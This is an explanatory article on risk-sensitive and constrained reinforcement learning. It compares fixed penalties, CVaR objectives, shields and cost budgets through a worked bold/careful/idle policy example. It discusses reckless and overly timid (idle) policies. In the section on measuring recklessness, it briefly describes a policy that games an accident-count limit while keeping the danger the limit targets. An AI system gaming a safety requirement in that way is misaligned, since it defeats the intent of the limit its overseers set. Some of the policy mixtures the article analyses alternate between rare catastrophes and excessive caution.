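# Risk-sensitive and constrained reinforcement learning as controls on reckless and timid policies

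## Reckless and timid policies, and three ways to limit risk

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its situation (the state), takes an action, and receives a number (the reward) that scores the result. It then acts again from the new state. One complete run, such as one delivery by a warehouse robot, is an episode, and the total reward in an episode is its return. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase returns. Risk-sensitive and constrained reinforcement learning are families of methods for tasks where a high return is not enough, because some ways of raising it occasionally break something or hurt someone.

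The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it by five things: the states, the actions, the rewards, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. The standard goal is the policy π with the highest average return,

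J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, E is the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In short episodes γ can be 1, and J(π) is then simply the average return.

García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing the average return does not necessarily avoid occasional large losses. They reproduce an example by Matthias Heger in which two policies average 311 and 310 (leaving out a small term common to both). The worst case of the first is 44, while the second never falls below 310. Maximizing the average selects the first policy, which gains one point on average but has a worst case 266 points lower.

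### Bold, careful and idle

A slightly richer example has three policies. Every negative outcome counts as one accident, whatever its size.

| Policy | Possible returns | Average return | Accidents per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 20 (98%), −200 (2%) | 15.6 | 0.02 |
| Careful | 10 (99%), −20 (1%) | 9.7 | 0.01 |
| Idle | 0 (always) | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes average return will choose the bold policy. Over 1,000 episodes, the bold policy earns about 15,600 and the careful policy about 9,700, even after subtracting the bold policy's roughly 20 losses of 200. If −200 is the true price of a broken machine, the bold policy may well be the right choice. That choice becomes a problem when −200 is only a guess at how bad it is to injure a person.

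Robots do sometimes end up idle. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a failure called paralysis, in which a robot replans at every tick and each time rates doing nothing as slightly better than committing to either of two routes. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that training with excessive incentives to avoid risk can also produce policies that never reach the goal.

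### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

The obvious fix is to subtract a fixed penalty p for every accident. Bold then averages 15.6 − 0.02p, careful averages 9.7 − 0.01p, and idle stays at 0. Bold has the highest average when p is below 590, and careful does when p is between 590 and 970. Above 970, careful's average is negative and the best policy is to do nothing. A suitable penalty therefore exists, but finding it took the exact returns and accident rates of all three policies, which nobody has before training. A requirement such as "at most one accident in 100 episodes" doesn't determine either threshold.

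Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) make the general argument against relying on a penalty for safety in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced the Safety Gym test environments. They argue that too small a penalty leaves the agent unsafe, too severe a penalty may stop it from learning anything, and no one can translate the safety requirement into the right penalty and check it before training. They also object that a penalty that produces a safe policy by the end of training doesn't ensure that the agent meets the requirement during training.

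Experiments support the first objection. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot earned its reward but incurred very high safety costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept those costs low but never learned to earn any reward. The result shows that the method is sensitive to the coefficient, but a usable value may lie between 1 and 5, since they tried only 1, 5 and 50. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same difficulty for agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings: a low fixed penalty may not ensure safety, while a high one discourages exploration and destabilizes training.

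Sometimes no penalty works. If bold's good outcome gives a reward of 30 instead of 20, bold's average rises to 25.4. Bold then beats idle for every penalty below 1,270, and careful is never the best of the three. As p rises, the agent switches directly from bold to idle, although careful is still the best single policy of the three that keeps to one accident in 100 episodes. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same thing for the one-variable problem of minimizing cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. Any penalty weight below 1 sends x to π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 sends it to 0, which over-satisfies the limit and gives up performance. This happens because, on a plot of the best achievable performance against the level of the constraint, a fixed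 weight can reach only the points on the curve's convex envelope, which exclude any solution in a dent.

Their other complaint is that penalties weaken accountability. Loosening a stated limit is visible, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient also loosens the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. Still, Ramirez and colleagues, who write about deep learning in general, accept that penalties suit soft preferences and that moderate tuning often gives serviceable results.

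Some researchers defend the penalty outright. *ROSARL* (2023) argues that designers should aim for a better reward function instead of adding a second signal and a new learning objective, and notes that methods with explicit constraints may still violate them unacceptably often because of the large cost thresholds typically in use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) goes further and shows how to calculate a sufficient penalty. The argument runs as follows:

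- Rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps.
- An unsafe state is a trap, which pays −C at every step from then on.
- After a safe action, the agent can always continue without ever meeting a violation.

The unsafe action therefore yields at most r_max per step for H steps and −C per step after that, while the safe action yields at least r_min per step forever. The safe action has the higher discounted return whenever C is greater than (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

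The third assumption matters most. *Safe Value Functions* (2021), which examines when a constant penalty and a safety constraint have the same solution, likewise assumes that the agent starts only in states from which it can avoid failure. If some useful policy has no accidents, a large enough penalty can select it. In the example, only idle has no accidents, so a penalty large enough to rule out every accident produces the idle agent. The case against fixed penalties is therefore strongest for tasks in which any useful work carries some risk, which probably include most of the tasks for which people want these methods.

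### Three controls

One alternative is to change the agent's objective so that bad outcomes weigh more than they do in an average. The extreme version considers only the worst case. In the example, it ranks idle (0) above careful (−20) and bold (−200), so it avoids recklessness by choosing the policy that does nothing. García and Fernández describe the worst-case criterion as too restrictive in general. They cite an experiment by Chris Gaskett in which a worst-case learner, walking near a simulated cliff, was so pessimistic that the method could do more harm than good. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, is a compromise. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it covers only the worse outcomes. Distributional reinforcement learning supplies the information that such an objective needs, because the agent learns the whole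 distribution of returns and not only its mean. Ray and colleagues object to the entire approach because a single reward signal mixes up doing the job badly with doing it dangerously, so a robot that is slow and a robot that hits someone can earn the same return.

A second control gives the agent a cost, a signal separate from reward that counts unsafe events. The agent maximizes reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget d. This setup is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). With d = 0.01 accidents per episode, careful is the best policy in the original example, and nobody has to guess a penalty. Many algorithms still use a penalty internally, the Lagrange multiplier λ, but they raise it when expected cost is above the budget and lower it when expected cost is below. Ray and colleagues argue that a budget also suits safety requirements because there is usually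 a point beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. Someone still has to choose d, and García and Fernández observe that a poor choice can be too permissive or too restrictive. Someone also has to write the cost function, so critics say that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. Ray and colleagues reply that a rule like "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward does.

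The third control is a shield, which sits between the agent and the world and blocks unsafe actions. It uses a model of the environment to estimate how likely a proposed action is to end in an accident, and removes or replaces the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold δ. An agent can't learn from a penalty for accidents until an accident has happened. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that a filter of this kind corrects the action beforehand, and that the size of the correction measures how unsafe the proposed action was. If the bold policy's losses all come from one manoeuvre, such as cutting across a blind corner, a good shield could remove that manoeuvre and leave the rest of the policy alone. A shield that is too cautious brings back the idle policy. *The Irrational Machine* lists, among the causes of paralysis, collision margins so conservative that they rule out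 the first step of every available route.

### Measuring recklessness and timidity

A reckless policy accepts a small chance of catastrophe for a higher average return. A timid policy gives up much more return than the safety requirement demands. Both definitions need a stated requirement before anyone can measure anything. Write C(π) for the expected number of accidents per episode under policy π, and let

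J*(d) = the highest J(π) among policies with C(π) ≤ d.

We can then measure recklessness by how far C(π) exceeds d and how much average return the policy gains over J*(d) by exceeding it. For a policy within the budget, we can measure timidity by the gap J*(d) − J(π).

| Budget d | Best policy within it | Bold | Careful | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Idle | over budget | over budget | gap 0 |
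| 0.01 | Careful | over budget | gap 0 | gap 9.7 |
| 0.02 | Bold | gap 0 | gap 5.9 | gap 15.6 |

Where a policy falls on this scale depends on the safety requirement. Idle earns nothing in every row, but if the requirement is no accidents at all, its gap is zero and it is not timid. Meeting that requirement lowers the return by 9.7 compared with careful. Careful is the best available policy at d = 0.01 but gives up more than a third of the attainable return at d = 0.02. A low return alone therefore doesn't show that a policy is timid. If the return drops after someone adds a safety method, the requirement may make the drop unavoidable, or the method may have made the policy more cautious than necessary. Only the gap can distinguish the two. How large a gap counts as "much more" is a matter of judgement.

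The bottom row also shows a weakness of counting accidents, which is that the count ignores their size. A budget of 0.02 allows the bold policy, which loses 200 in one episode out of 50, because the count treats that loss the same as the careful policy's loss of 20. Meeting the stated limit while keeping the danger it was meant to remove is gaming, and a low accident count cannot rule it out.

Theoretical work routinely uses the gap. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) compares the learner with the optimal policy under a cost budget, and gives the learner a strictly safe baseline policy to start from. Such a baseline can be timid. For example, the fallback in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) keeps the agent safe by acting conservatively, which lowers its return.

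Empirical comparisons are harder because J*(d) is usually unknown. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it. Between two agents that satisfy it, one dominates if it is better on either return or the rate of unsafe events over the whole of training, and no worse on the other. In the example, these rules sensibly rank idle above bold at d = 0.01. But neither careful nor idle dominates the other, since careful earns more and idle has fewer accidents, so the rules may rank no agent above one that does nothing.

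### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof holds for every task that meets its assumptions, even for accidents too rare to observe. But it doesn't establish whether a particular robot or market meets those assumptions, and the penalty calculation above shows how much can depend on one line.

Small experiments are the best place to measure timidity. When a task has few states and known probabilities, Achiam and colleagues note that linear programming gives the optimal policy under a budget, so we can calculate exactly how far a learned policy falls short of it. But results on small tasks may not carry over to larger ones. García and Fernández remarked in 2015 that one early method, which combined a learned return distribution with CVaR, had been shown to work only on a problem with 14 states.

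Shared benchmarks test many methods on the same larger tasks. According to Ray and colleagues, papers before Safety Gym used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made methods difficult to compare. A benchmark mostly ranks methods against each other, so if every method is timid, the best of them may still look good. Ray and colleagues also describe their tasks as inspired by practical safety issues in robotics, not as exact simulations of them.

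Field trials test what the other three assume, such as whether the sensors detect the hazard and whether the cost signal counts the right events. But the trials are short. A trial of 50 episodes has about a 36% chance of missing bold's 2% accident, and it takes 149 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For an accident that happens once in 10,000 episodes, it takes about 30,000. A field trial without accidents is therefore decent evidence that an agent can do useful work under a safety rule, but it is only weak evidence that the rule has eliminated a rare catastrophe.

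## What the mathematics of CVaR and distributional objectives shows

CVaR is computed using the α-quantile, which separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. It is the smallest return z for which the policy has at least an α chance of returning z or less, and is known in finance as value at risk. The bold policy returns −200 in 2% of episodes and 20 in the other 98%, so its 5% quantile is 20. The careful policy's is 10 and the idle policy's is 0. An agent that maximized the 5% quantile would therefore choose the bold policy, because an accident with a 2% chance lies below the 5% mark and doesn't affect the quantile, however large the loss.

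CVaR takes the average of all the quantiles up to α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_u(Z) du,

where Z is the return and q_u(Z) is its u-quantile. For bold at α = 5%, two of the five percentage points are accidents and the other three are ordinary episodes, so its CVaR is (2 × −200 + 3 × 20)/5 = −68. Careful scores (1 × −20 + 4 × 10)/5 = 4, and idle scores 0. At α = 1% the worst outcomes are all accidents, so bold scores −200, careful scores −20 and idle wins.

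Many papers describe CVaR more simply as the average of all returns at or below the quantile. This description is correct only if no single return has a sizeable probability. For the bold policy at the 5% level, the quantile is 20 and every episode returns 20 or less, so the simpler description gives the ordinary average, 15.6.

An equivalent formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, underlies most of the algorithms below:

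CVaR_α(Z) = max over s of { s − (1/α) E[(s − Z)⁺] }.

Here (s − Z)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below a threshold s, or zero if it doesn't. The best threshold is the α-quantile. With s = 20, the bold policy has a shortfall of 220 in 2% of episodes, so its average shortfall is 4.4 and its CVaR is again 20 − 4.4/0.05 = −68.

### One dial from reckless to timid

The same formula gives each policy's score at any risk level α. Bold scores 20 − 4.4/α when α is at least 0.02, careful scores 10 − 0.3/α when α is at least 0.01, and idle always scores 0. An agent that maximizes CVaR therefore chooses bold when α is above 0.41, careful when it is between 0.03 and 0.41, and idle when it is below 0.03.

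| Risk level α | Bold | Careful | Idle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.6 | 9.7 | 0 | Bold |
| 50% | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0 | Bold |
| 5% | −68 | 4 | 0 | Careful |
| 1% | −200 | −20 | 0 | Idle |

CVaR can produce a reckless or a timid policy, depending on α. Setting α to 50% still selects the bold policy, while lowering it to 1% for safety produces an agent that does nothing. α is the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages over, not a permitted accident rate. As with the fixed penalty, the values at which the preferred policy changes depend on the returns and accident rates of the available policies.

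CVaR succeeds in one case where every fixed penalty failed. When bold's good outcome has a reward of 30, CVaR selects careful for any α between 0.03 and about 0.22. This works because CVaR depends on the size of the losses, and the loss from careful's accident is a tenth of the loss from bold's. If careful's accident also had a loss of 200, the agent would switch directly from bold to idle at an α of about 0.15 and would again never choose careful.

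### CVaR as robustness to a wrong model

CVaR is also a worst-case average. Suppose an adversary may change the probabilities of the outcomes, but can't make any outcome more than 1/α times as likely as before. The lowest average return the adversary can produce is exactly the CVaR. At α = 5%, the limit is a factor of 20. The adversary raises the probability of bold's accident from 2% to 40%, which gives 0.4 × −200 + 0.6 × 20 = −68. It raises the probability of careful's accident from 1% to 20%, which gives 4.

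Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended this interpretation to tasks with many steps. Their adversary multiplies the probability of each transition between states by some factor, but the product of the factors along any path may not exceed 1/α, so it can't make the worst happen at every step. If the limit is 20, the adversary could make one bad transition 20 times as likely, or two bad transitions about 4.5 times as likely each.

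If an engineer estimates careful's accident rate at 1% and the true rate is anything up to 20%, the average return is still guaranteed to be at least 4. But this guarantee covers only errors in probabilities, and only up to a factor of 1/α. Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the changes to the probabilities are multiplicative, so they affect only events whose probability isn't zero. A hazard missing from the model is therefore ignored at every risk level. The guarantee also doesn't help if −200 is a poor estimate of how bad the accident is.

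CVaR can also favor a policy that risks a very rare catastrophe. Suppose bold's accident happened once in 10,000 episodes and caused a loss of 5,000. At α = 5%, the adversary can raise the accident's probability only to 0.2%, so bold scores about 10, compared with careful's 4. The agent would choose bold despite a small chance of losing 250 times what it earns in an ordinary episode.

### The CVaR policy gradient

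To use CVaR in training, an agent has to estimate how changes to its policy would affect it. In a policy gradient method, the policy is usually a neural network that gives each action a probability, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ in the direction that improves the objective. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived that direction for CVaR. One update works as follows:

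1. Run the current policy π_θ for N episodes and record the return R_i of each.
2. Sort the returns and take the one at position αN, rounded up, as the estimate q̂ of the α-quantile.
3. Discard every episode that returned more than q̂.
4. For each remaining episode, find the change in θ that would make its actions more likely, and multiply that change by R_i − q̂.
5. Add up the results, divide by αN, and move θ a small step in that direction.

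As a formula, the estimated gradient is

(1/αN) Σ (R_i − q̂) Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_{i,t} | s_{i,t}),

where the first sum runs over the episodes with R_i ≤ q̂ and the second over the steps of each episode. Since R_i − q̂ is never positive, the update pushes down the probability of the actions in bad episodes, and it pushes hardest for the worst ones.

Subtracting the quantile q̂ is essential because the cut-off moves when the policy changes, and the subtraction accounts for that movement. In the ordinary policy gradient, by contrast, a designer can subtract any constant from the return without biasing the result. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary method to the worst episodes gives an inconsistent estimate, and they construct a case in which its error can be arbitrarily large. The bias of their own estimate shrinks at a rate of 1/√N, and they prove that the resulting algorithm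 converges to a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve.

However, the method wastes most of its data. In 1,000 episodes of the bold policy, about 20 end in an accident. At α = 5% the method keeps the worst 50, but 30 of those have a return of 20, which equals the quantile, so they contribute nothing. The agent therefore learns from only about 20 episodes. Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that small values of α make the estimate noisy, and they recommend importance sampling, which samples bad outcomes more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

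At α = 1% the problem is worse. The worst ten episodes all returned −200, which is also the quantile, so every difference is zero. The agent gets no signal, even though every episode it examined was an accident. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, explain that the gradient vanishes whenever the worst returns are all equal. The proofs by Tamar and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that returns vary continuously. Luo and Delage also list blindness to success among the drawbacks of discarding good episodes, since the agent can't learn from them.

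### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the bad outcomes by learning the whole distribution of possible returns. An ordinary value-based agent learns only Q(x, a), the average return after taking action a in state x. It uses a recursion called the Bellman equation, which sets the value now equal to the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A distributional agent applies the same recursion to the whole distribution.

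A common way to store that range is as N quantiles. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) builds on a scheme that places the quantiles at levels (i − 0.5)/N for i from 1 to N. With N = 50, the lowest level is 1%, so Bold's lowest quantile is −200 and the other 49 are 20. Their average is 15.6 and their CVaR at 5% is −68, both exactly right. With N = 10, the lowest level is 5%, so all ten quantiles are 20 and none of them reflects the accident. Evenly spaced quantiles would need an N of about 5,000 to capture an accident that happens once in 10,000 episodes.

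The agent learns each quantile by adjusting its estimate up and down by different amounts. For the 5% quantile, the estimate rises by 0.05 times the step size when a sampled return is above it and falls by 0.95 times the step size when a sampled return is below it. These adjustments balance when 5% of the samples are below the estimate. In a task with many steps, each sample is the reward just received plus a discounted quantile from the next state, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the end of an episode. Every sample moves every estimate, so the agent also learns from good outcomes.

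In standard distributional reinforcement learning, as Lim and Malik describe it, the agent learns the distribution of returns for each action and then takes the action with the highest average. It would correctly learn that the bold policy has a 2% chance of −200, but would still choose that policy because of its average of 15.6. Learning distributions has produced better policies on many difficult tasks, but the agent takes fewer risks only if its rule for choosing actions uses something other than the mean.

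### Static and nested CVaR

In a task with several steps, CVaR can mean two things. Static CVaR looks at the return of the whole episode and averages the worst α of episodes. Nested CVaR, also called dynamic or iterated CVaR, applies the measure at every step. Moghimi and Ku (2026), in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, write the nested version as

ρ(R₀ + γρ(R₁ + γρ(R₂ + …))),

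where ρ is CVaR at level α and R_t is the reward at step t. Calculating it starts at the last step and works backwards, and each step considers only the worst α of what can follow.

The difference grows quickly with the number of steps. In an undiscounted task, for example, each step might independently give a reward of 10 with 95% probability and −100 with 5% probability.

| Steps | Average return | Static CVaR at 5% | Nested CVaR at 5% | Chance that every step loses |
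|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | −100 | −100 | 5% |
| 2 | 9 | −95.5 | −200 | 0.25% |
| 10 | 45 | about −148 | −1,000 | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1,000 | 4,500 | about 2,900 | −100,000 | practically zero |

With two steps, nested CVaR at 5% depends only on the 0.25% of episodes in which both steps lose. With ten steps, it counts all ten as losses, although the worst 5% of episodes contain about 2.3 losses on average. Over 1,000 steps the gains and losses largely even out, so a static agent would accept the task, but a nested agent would still prefer to do nothing. Chow and colleagues call the nested version very conservative because its adversary can multiply the probability of bad outcomes by up to 1/α at every step, whereas the static adversary has to spread a single factor of 1/α over the whole path.

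Some researchers want that extra caution. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that in driving and medical treatment planning, people strongly prefer policies with a low risk of catastrophe at every stage. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025), static CVaR favours actions that do well overall, while the nested version keeps the agent out of catastrophic states. The preference for nested CVaR is reasonable if a single bad step is irreversible, but much weaker if losses are ordinary setbacks that later steps can make up for.

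However, Lim and Malik show that nested CVaR can also be too optimistic, so it isn't always more cautious than static CVaR. Suppose that a robot takes its normal route on 90% of days, with a 98% chance of returning 10 and a 2% chance of a crash that returns −100. On the other 10% of days, it takes a diversion that always returns −40. At α = 5%, the normal route scores −34 and the diversion scores −40. Diversions have the lower score and happen on more than 5% of days, so nested CVaR is −40 and the crashes don't affect it. Static CVaR is −61.6, because the worst 5% of all days consists of crashes (1.8%) and diversions (3.2%).

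### Why a static agent may need a memory

The nested version is cautious but easier to work with. Its best policy depends only on the current state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. It is also time-consistent, meaning that a plan that is best at the start is still best when the agent reapplies the same criterion later. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) reports an earlier proof that only risk measures that apply a static measure repeatedly are time-consistent.

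Static CVaR generally lacks both properties. Suppose that an episode begins with a 4% chance of a setback that costs 100. Whether or not the setback has happened, the agent then reaches the same junction, where it can pass and get 0, or take an even bet on winning 30 or losing 20. The static CVaR at 5% depends on when it bets:

| Rule at the junction | Static CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|
| Always pass | −80 |
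| Always bet | −80 |
| Bet only after a setback | −76 |
| Bet only without a setback | −84 |

The best rule requires the agent to remember whether it had the setback. After a setback, the episode will be among the worst 5% whatever the agent does. CVaR is an ordinary average within that group, so a bet worth 5 on average improves it. Without a setback, losing the bet would add a new bad episode to the group. Lim and Malik explain that an agent that has already collected enough reward can also take riskier actions, because even a bad result leaves its total above the threshold.

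The example also shows that CVaR is time-inconsistent. An agent that reaches the junction after a setback and recalculates the 5% CVaR from that point will score the bet at −20 and decline it, abandoning the plan that was best at the start.

Bäuerle and Ott (2011) gave a correct solution, which adds the running total of rewards to the state. For a fixed threshold s, the agent then has an ordinary task in which every reward is zero until the end, when it receives minus the shortfall below s. An outer search finds the best s. This is difficult in practice because the running total can take any value, and an agent may have to experience the same situation many times with different totals. Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, add that the final reward is zero in roughly a fraction 1 − α of the episodes, so most episodes contain little to learn from. Many algorithms avoid the running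 total and search only among policies that use the current state. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), several papers have shown that these policies aren't enough to optimize static CVaR.

### Two shortcuts that fail

Lim and Malik proved that a distributional agent can miss both the static and the nested optimum if it takes, in every state, the action whose learned distribution has the best CVaR. Dabney and colleagues proposed this shortcut in 2018, but *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that they didn't examine the theoretical properties of the resulting policies.

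In a version of their first counterexample, an attempt at a task has a 90% chance of succeeding and earning a reward of 1. If it fails, the agent can try once more with the same odds or take a guaranteed 0.01. An agent that always tries again fails in only 1% of episodes, so its static CVaR at 5% is 0.8. But an agent that recalculates CVaR after the first failure finds a 10% chance that the second attempt fails, so the worst 5% of its outcomes all score 0. It therefore takes the 0.01, which reduces its static CVaR for the whole episode to 0.01.

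In the second counterexample, the agent chooses at the start between a guaranteed 0.01 and the two attempts, with the second attempt now automatic. The attempts have a nested CVaR of 0, so the nested optimum is to take the 0.01. The shortcut uses the true distribution of the two attempts, which gives them a score of 0.8, so it chooses them and misses the nested optimum, although its choice is the sensible one. The underlying problem is that the agent mixes the two definitions by learning the distribution of the total return but applying a fresh α in every state.

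Chow and colleagues themselves proposed the other shortcut, in which the agent tracks a current risk level instead of past rewards. This level changes after each step according to how the adversary reweighted the next states. Because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, a program can cover the range with a fine grid, and a single calculation seemed to give the best policies for all starting levels. Many later papers adopted the method. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that it can give the wrong answer however fine the grid is.

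The counterexample has two equally likely starting states and α = 0.5. In the first, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble with a 40% chance of −50 and a 60% chance of 100. In the second, the reward is always 10. If the agent gambles, the worst half of all outcomes averages (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. If it takes the certain 0, the worst half averages 0, which is the best any policy can achieve. The method instead computes a value of 4, which is too high.

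The method gets the order of moves wrong. A real agent commits to a policy before the adversary chooses the weights that hurt it most, but the method lets the agent choose its action after seeing the weights. The agent then takes the certain 0 if the weight on the first state is low and the gamble, whose average is 40, if it is high. The adversary's best choice is a weight of 0.6, which gives 4. Moving second can only help the agent, so any error makes the result look better than it is, which is dangerous in a measure of risk.

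Hau and colleagues confirm that tracking the risk level gives correct evaluations of a fixed policy, and that the problem doesn't affect methods that track past rewards. Godbout and Durand later showed that part of the problem is independent of the algorithm, by constructing a task in which no single policy that depends on the state and current risk level is optimal for every starting α. A designer therefore can't count on training one agent this way and adjusting its caution afterwards. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

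### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Recent work accepts static CVaR as the goal and tries to make it cheaper to learn. Luo and Delage build on a finding by Hau and colleagues that a quantile, unlike CVaR, can be optimized correctly by a step-by-step recursion. They maximize

(1 − ω) CVaR_α(Z) + ω × (the average of the quantiles of Z below α),

with ω between 0 and 1. The two terms are the same quantity, so the goal doesn't change. But the program estimates the second term with the recursion, which uses all of the sampled data, including the good episodes. Their final policy still looks only at the current state, however, so it gives up whatever a memory of past rewards would have added.

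Return capping, which Luo and Delage credit to Mead and colleagues (2025), caps each episode's return at the α-quantile of the best policy's returns, then divides the capped total among the steps. With a cap of 20, an episode that earns 15 and then another 15 receives credit for 15 and then 5. The agent still learns from good episodes, up to the cap. The method's weakness is that the best policy's quantile isn't known in advance, so the program has to estimate it during training.

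Kim and Min keep the memory of past rewards in a residual budget, which is the threshold minus the rewards collected so far. Their agent learns two functions of the state, the budget and the action. One is the probability that the remaining return will stay within the budget, which would put the episode among the bad ones. The other is the expected remaining return, counted only in those bad episodes. The two functions satisfy a new Bellman equation in which each reward is weighted by the probability that the episode will end badly, so the agent gets a signal at every step. Kim and Min also vary the starting budget at random, so that the agent acts boldly in some training episodes and timidly in others. This is meant to keep it from settling too early on an overly conservative policy. They prove that each improvement step can't lower the best attainable CVaR, but the proof assumes that no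 single return has positive probability. That rules out simple cases like the bold policy, which has two possible returns.

Another option is to replace CVaR with a measure that has a natural recursion, such as the entropic risk measure, (1/β) log E[e^{βZ}] with a negative β. But this measure depends on exponentials of the return, which can be very large. With β = −0.1, a return of −200 becomes e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, show that such large values make training unstable, and they propose working with logarithms and limiting the size of the updates.

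Moghimi and Ku instead broaden the objective. Their method optimizes static spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of all the quantiles, with the heaviest weights on the worst. CVaR is the special case that gives equal weight to every quantile up to α and none to the rest. Another case mixes CVaR with the ordinary average:

ω E[Z] + (1 − ω) CVaR_α(Z).

The agent again tracks its past rewards. Moghimi and Ku prove convergence for tasks with finitely many states and actions. The mixture can correct the timidity of a small α, but the designer must choose ω as well as α. At α = 1%, pure CVaR selects the idle policy, while the mixture selects careful for any ω between about 0.67 and 0.97 and bold above that.

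## What the mathematics of cost budgets and Lagrange multipliers shows

Unlike the risk level α of a CVaR objective, the budget of a constrained Markov decision process states the permitted accident rate directly. Achiam and colleagues credit the standard formulation to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*:

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where C(π) is now the average total cost per episode, whatever the cost signal counts.

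The usual way to solve this is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ is never negative. A policy over the budget pays λ for each unit of excess cost, and a policy under the budget earns a credit at the same rate. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Keep λ fixed and change the policy to increase J(π) − λC(π). This is ordinary reinforcement learning in which each step pays its reward minus λ times its cost.
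2. Run the policy, estimate C(π), and replace λ with λ + η(C(π) − d), or with zero if that is negative. The step size η sets how fast the price moves.

If every accident adds one unit of cost, the first update solves the fixed-penalty problem, with the same thresholds of 590 and 970. With a budget of one accident in 100 episodes, any λ between these thresholds makes the careful policy the best response, and the agent can find that range by itself.

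### When the best policy is a coin toss

Suppose the budget is d = 0.015 accidents per episode. Bold exceeds it, and careful uses only two thirds of it. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between bold and careful has an average return of 12.65 and exactly 0.015 accidents per episode. No combination of the three policies can return more within this budget, because at λ = 590 bold and careful both score 3.8 on J(π) − λC(π) and idle scores 0, which limits the return to 3.8 + 590 × 0.015 = 12.65.

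The optimum therefore lies on the constraint boundary, where the policy uses the whole budget. A larger budget would always increase return here, by 590 per additional accident allowed, so the optimal policy leaves no margin. If the agent underestimates its accident rate even slightly, it will exceed the limit.

Randomizing is a general feature of these problems. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that explains Altman's results, gives an example with two states, where the agent maximizes reward while keeping the average of a second score at or above zero. In the right state, the agent automatically earns one unit of each. In the left state, staying earns nothing, while moving right earns one unit of reward and lowers the second score by one. If only the first step counts and 80% of episodes start on the left, the best policy moves right in a quarter of those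 episodes. If only half start on the left, it moves right every time.

What the agent should do on the left therefore depends on how often it starts on the right. Similarly, a cost budget covers all situations together, so a robot that works in a safe warehouse and a dangerous one can take more risk in the dangerous one if it uses little of the budget in the safe one.

Optimal policies can need only a little randomization. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies in which the number of constraints limits the amount of randomization along any trajectory. According to the blog post, companies may find even this hard to defend, because people will ask why what happened to them was decided at random. But the best policy without randomness can be far worse than the best policy with it, and even checking whether any non-random policy satisfies the constraints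 is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

The coin toss is more worrying in the example where no fixed penalty worked, in which bold's good outcome yields 30 and its average return is 25.4. At d = 0.01, careful returns 9.7, but an agent that plays bold half the time and idle the other half returns 12.7 with the same 0.01 accidents per episode. Alternating between recklessness and doing nothing is therefore a better solution to the constrained problem than being careful. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe as a general limitation of CMDPs that a policy can be optimal while mixing rare catastrophes with frequent excessive caution.

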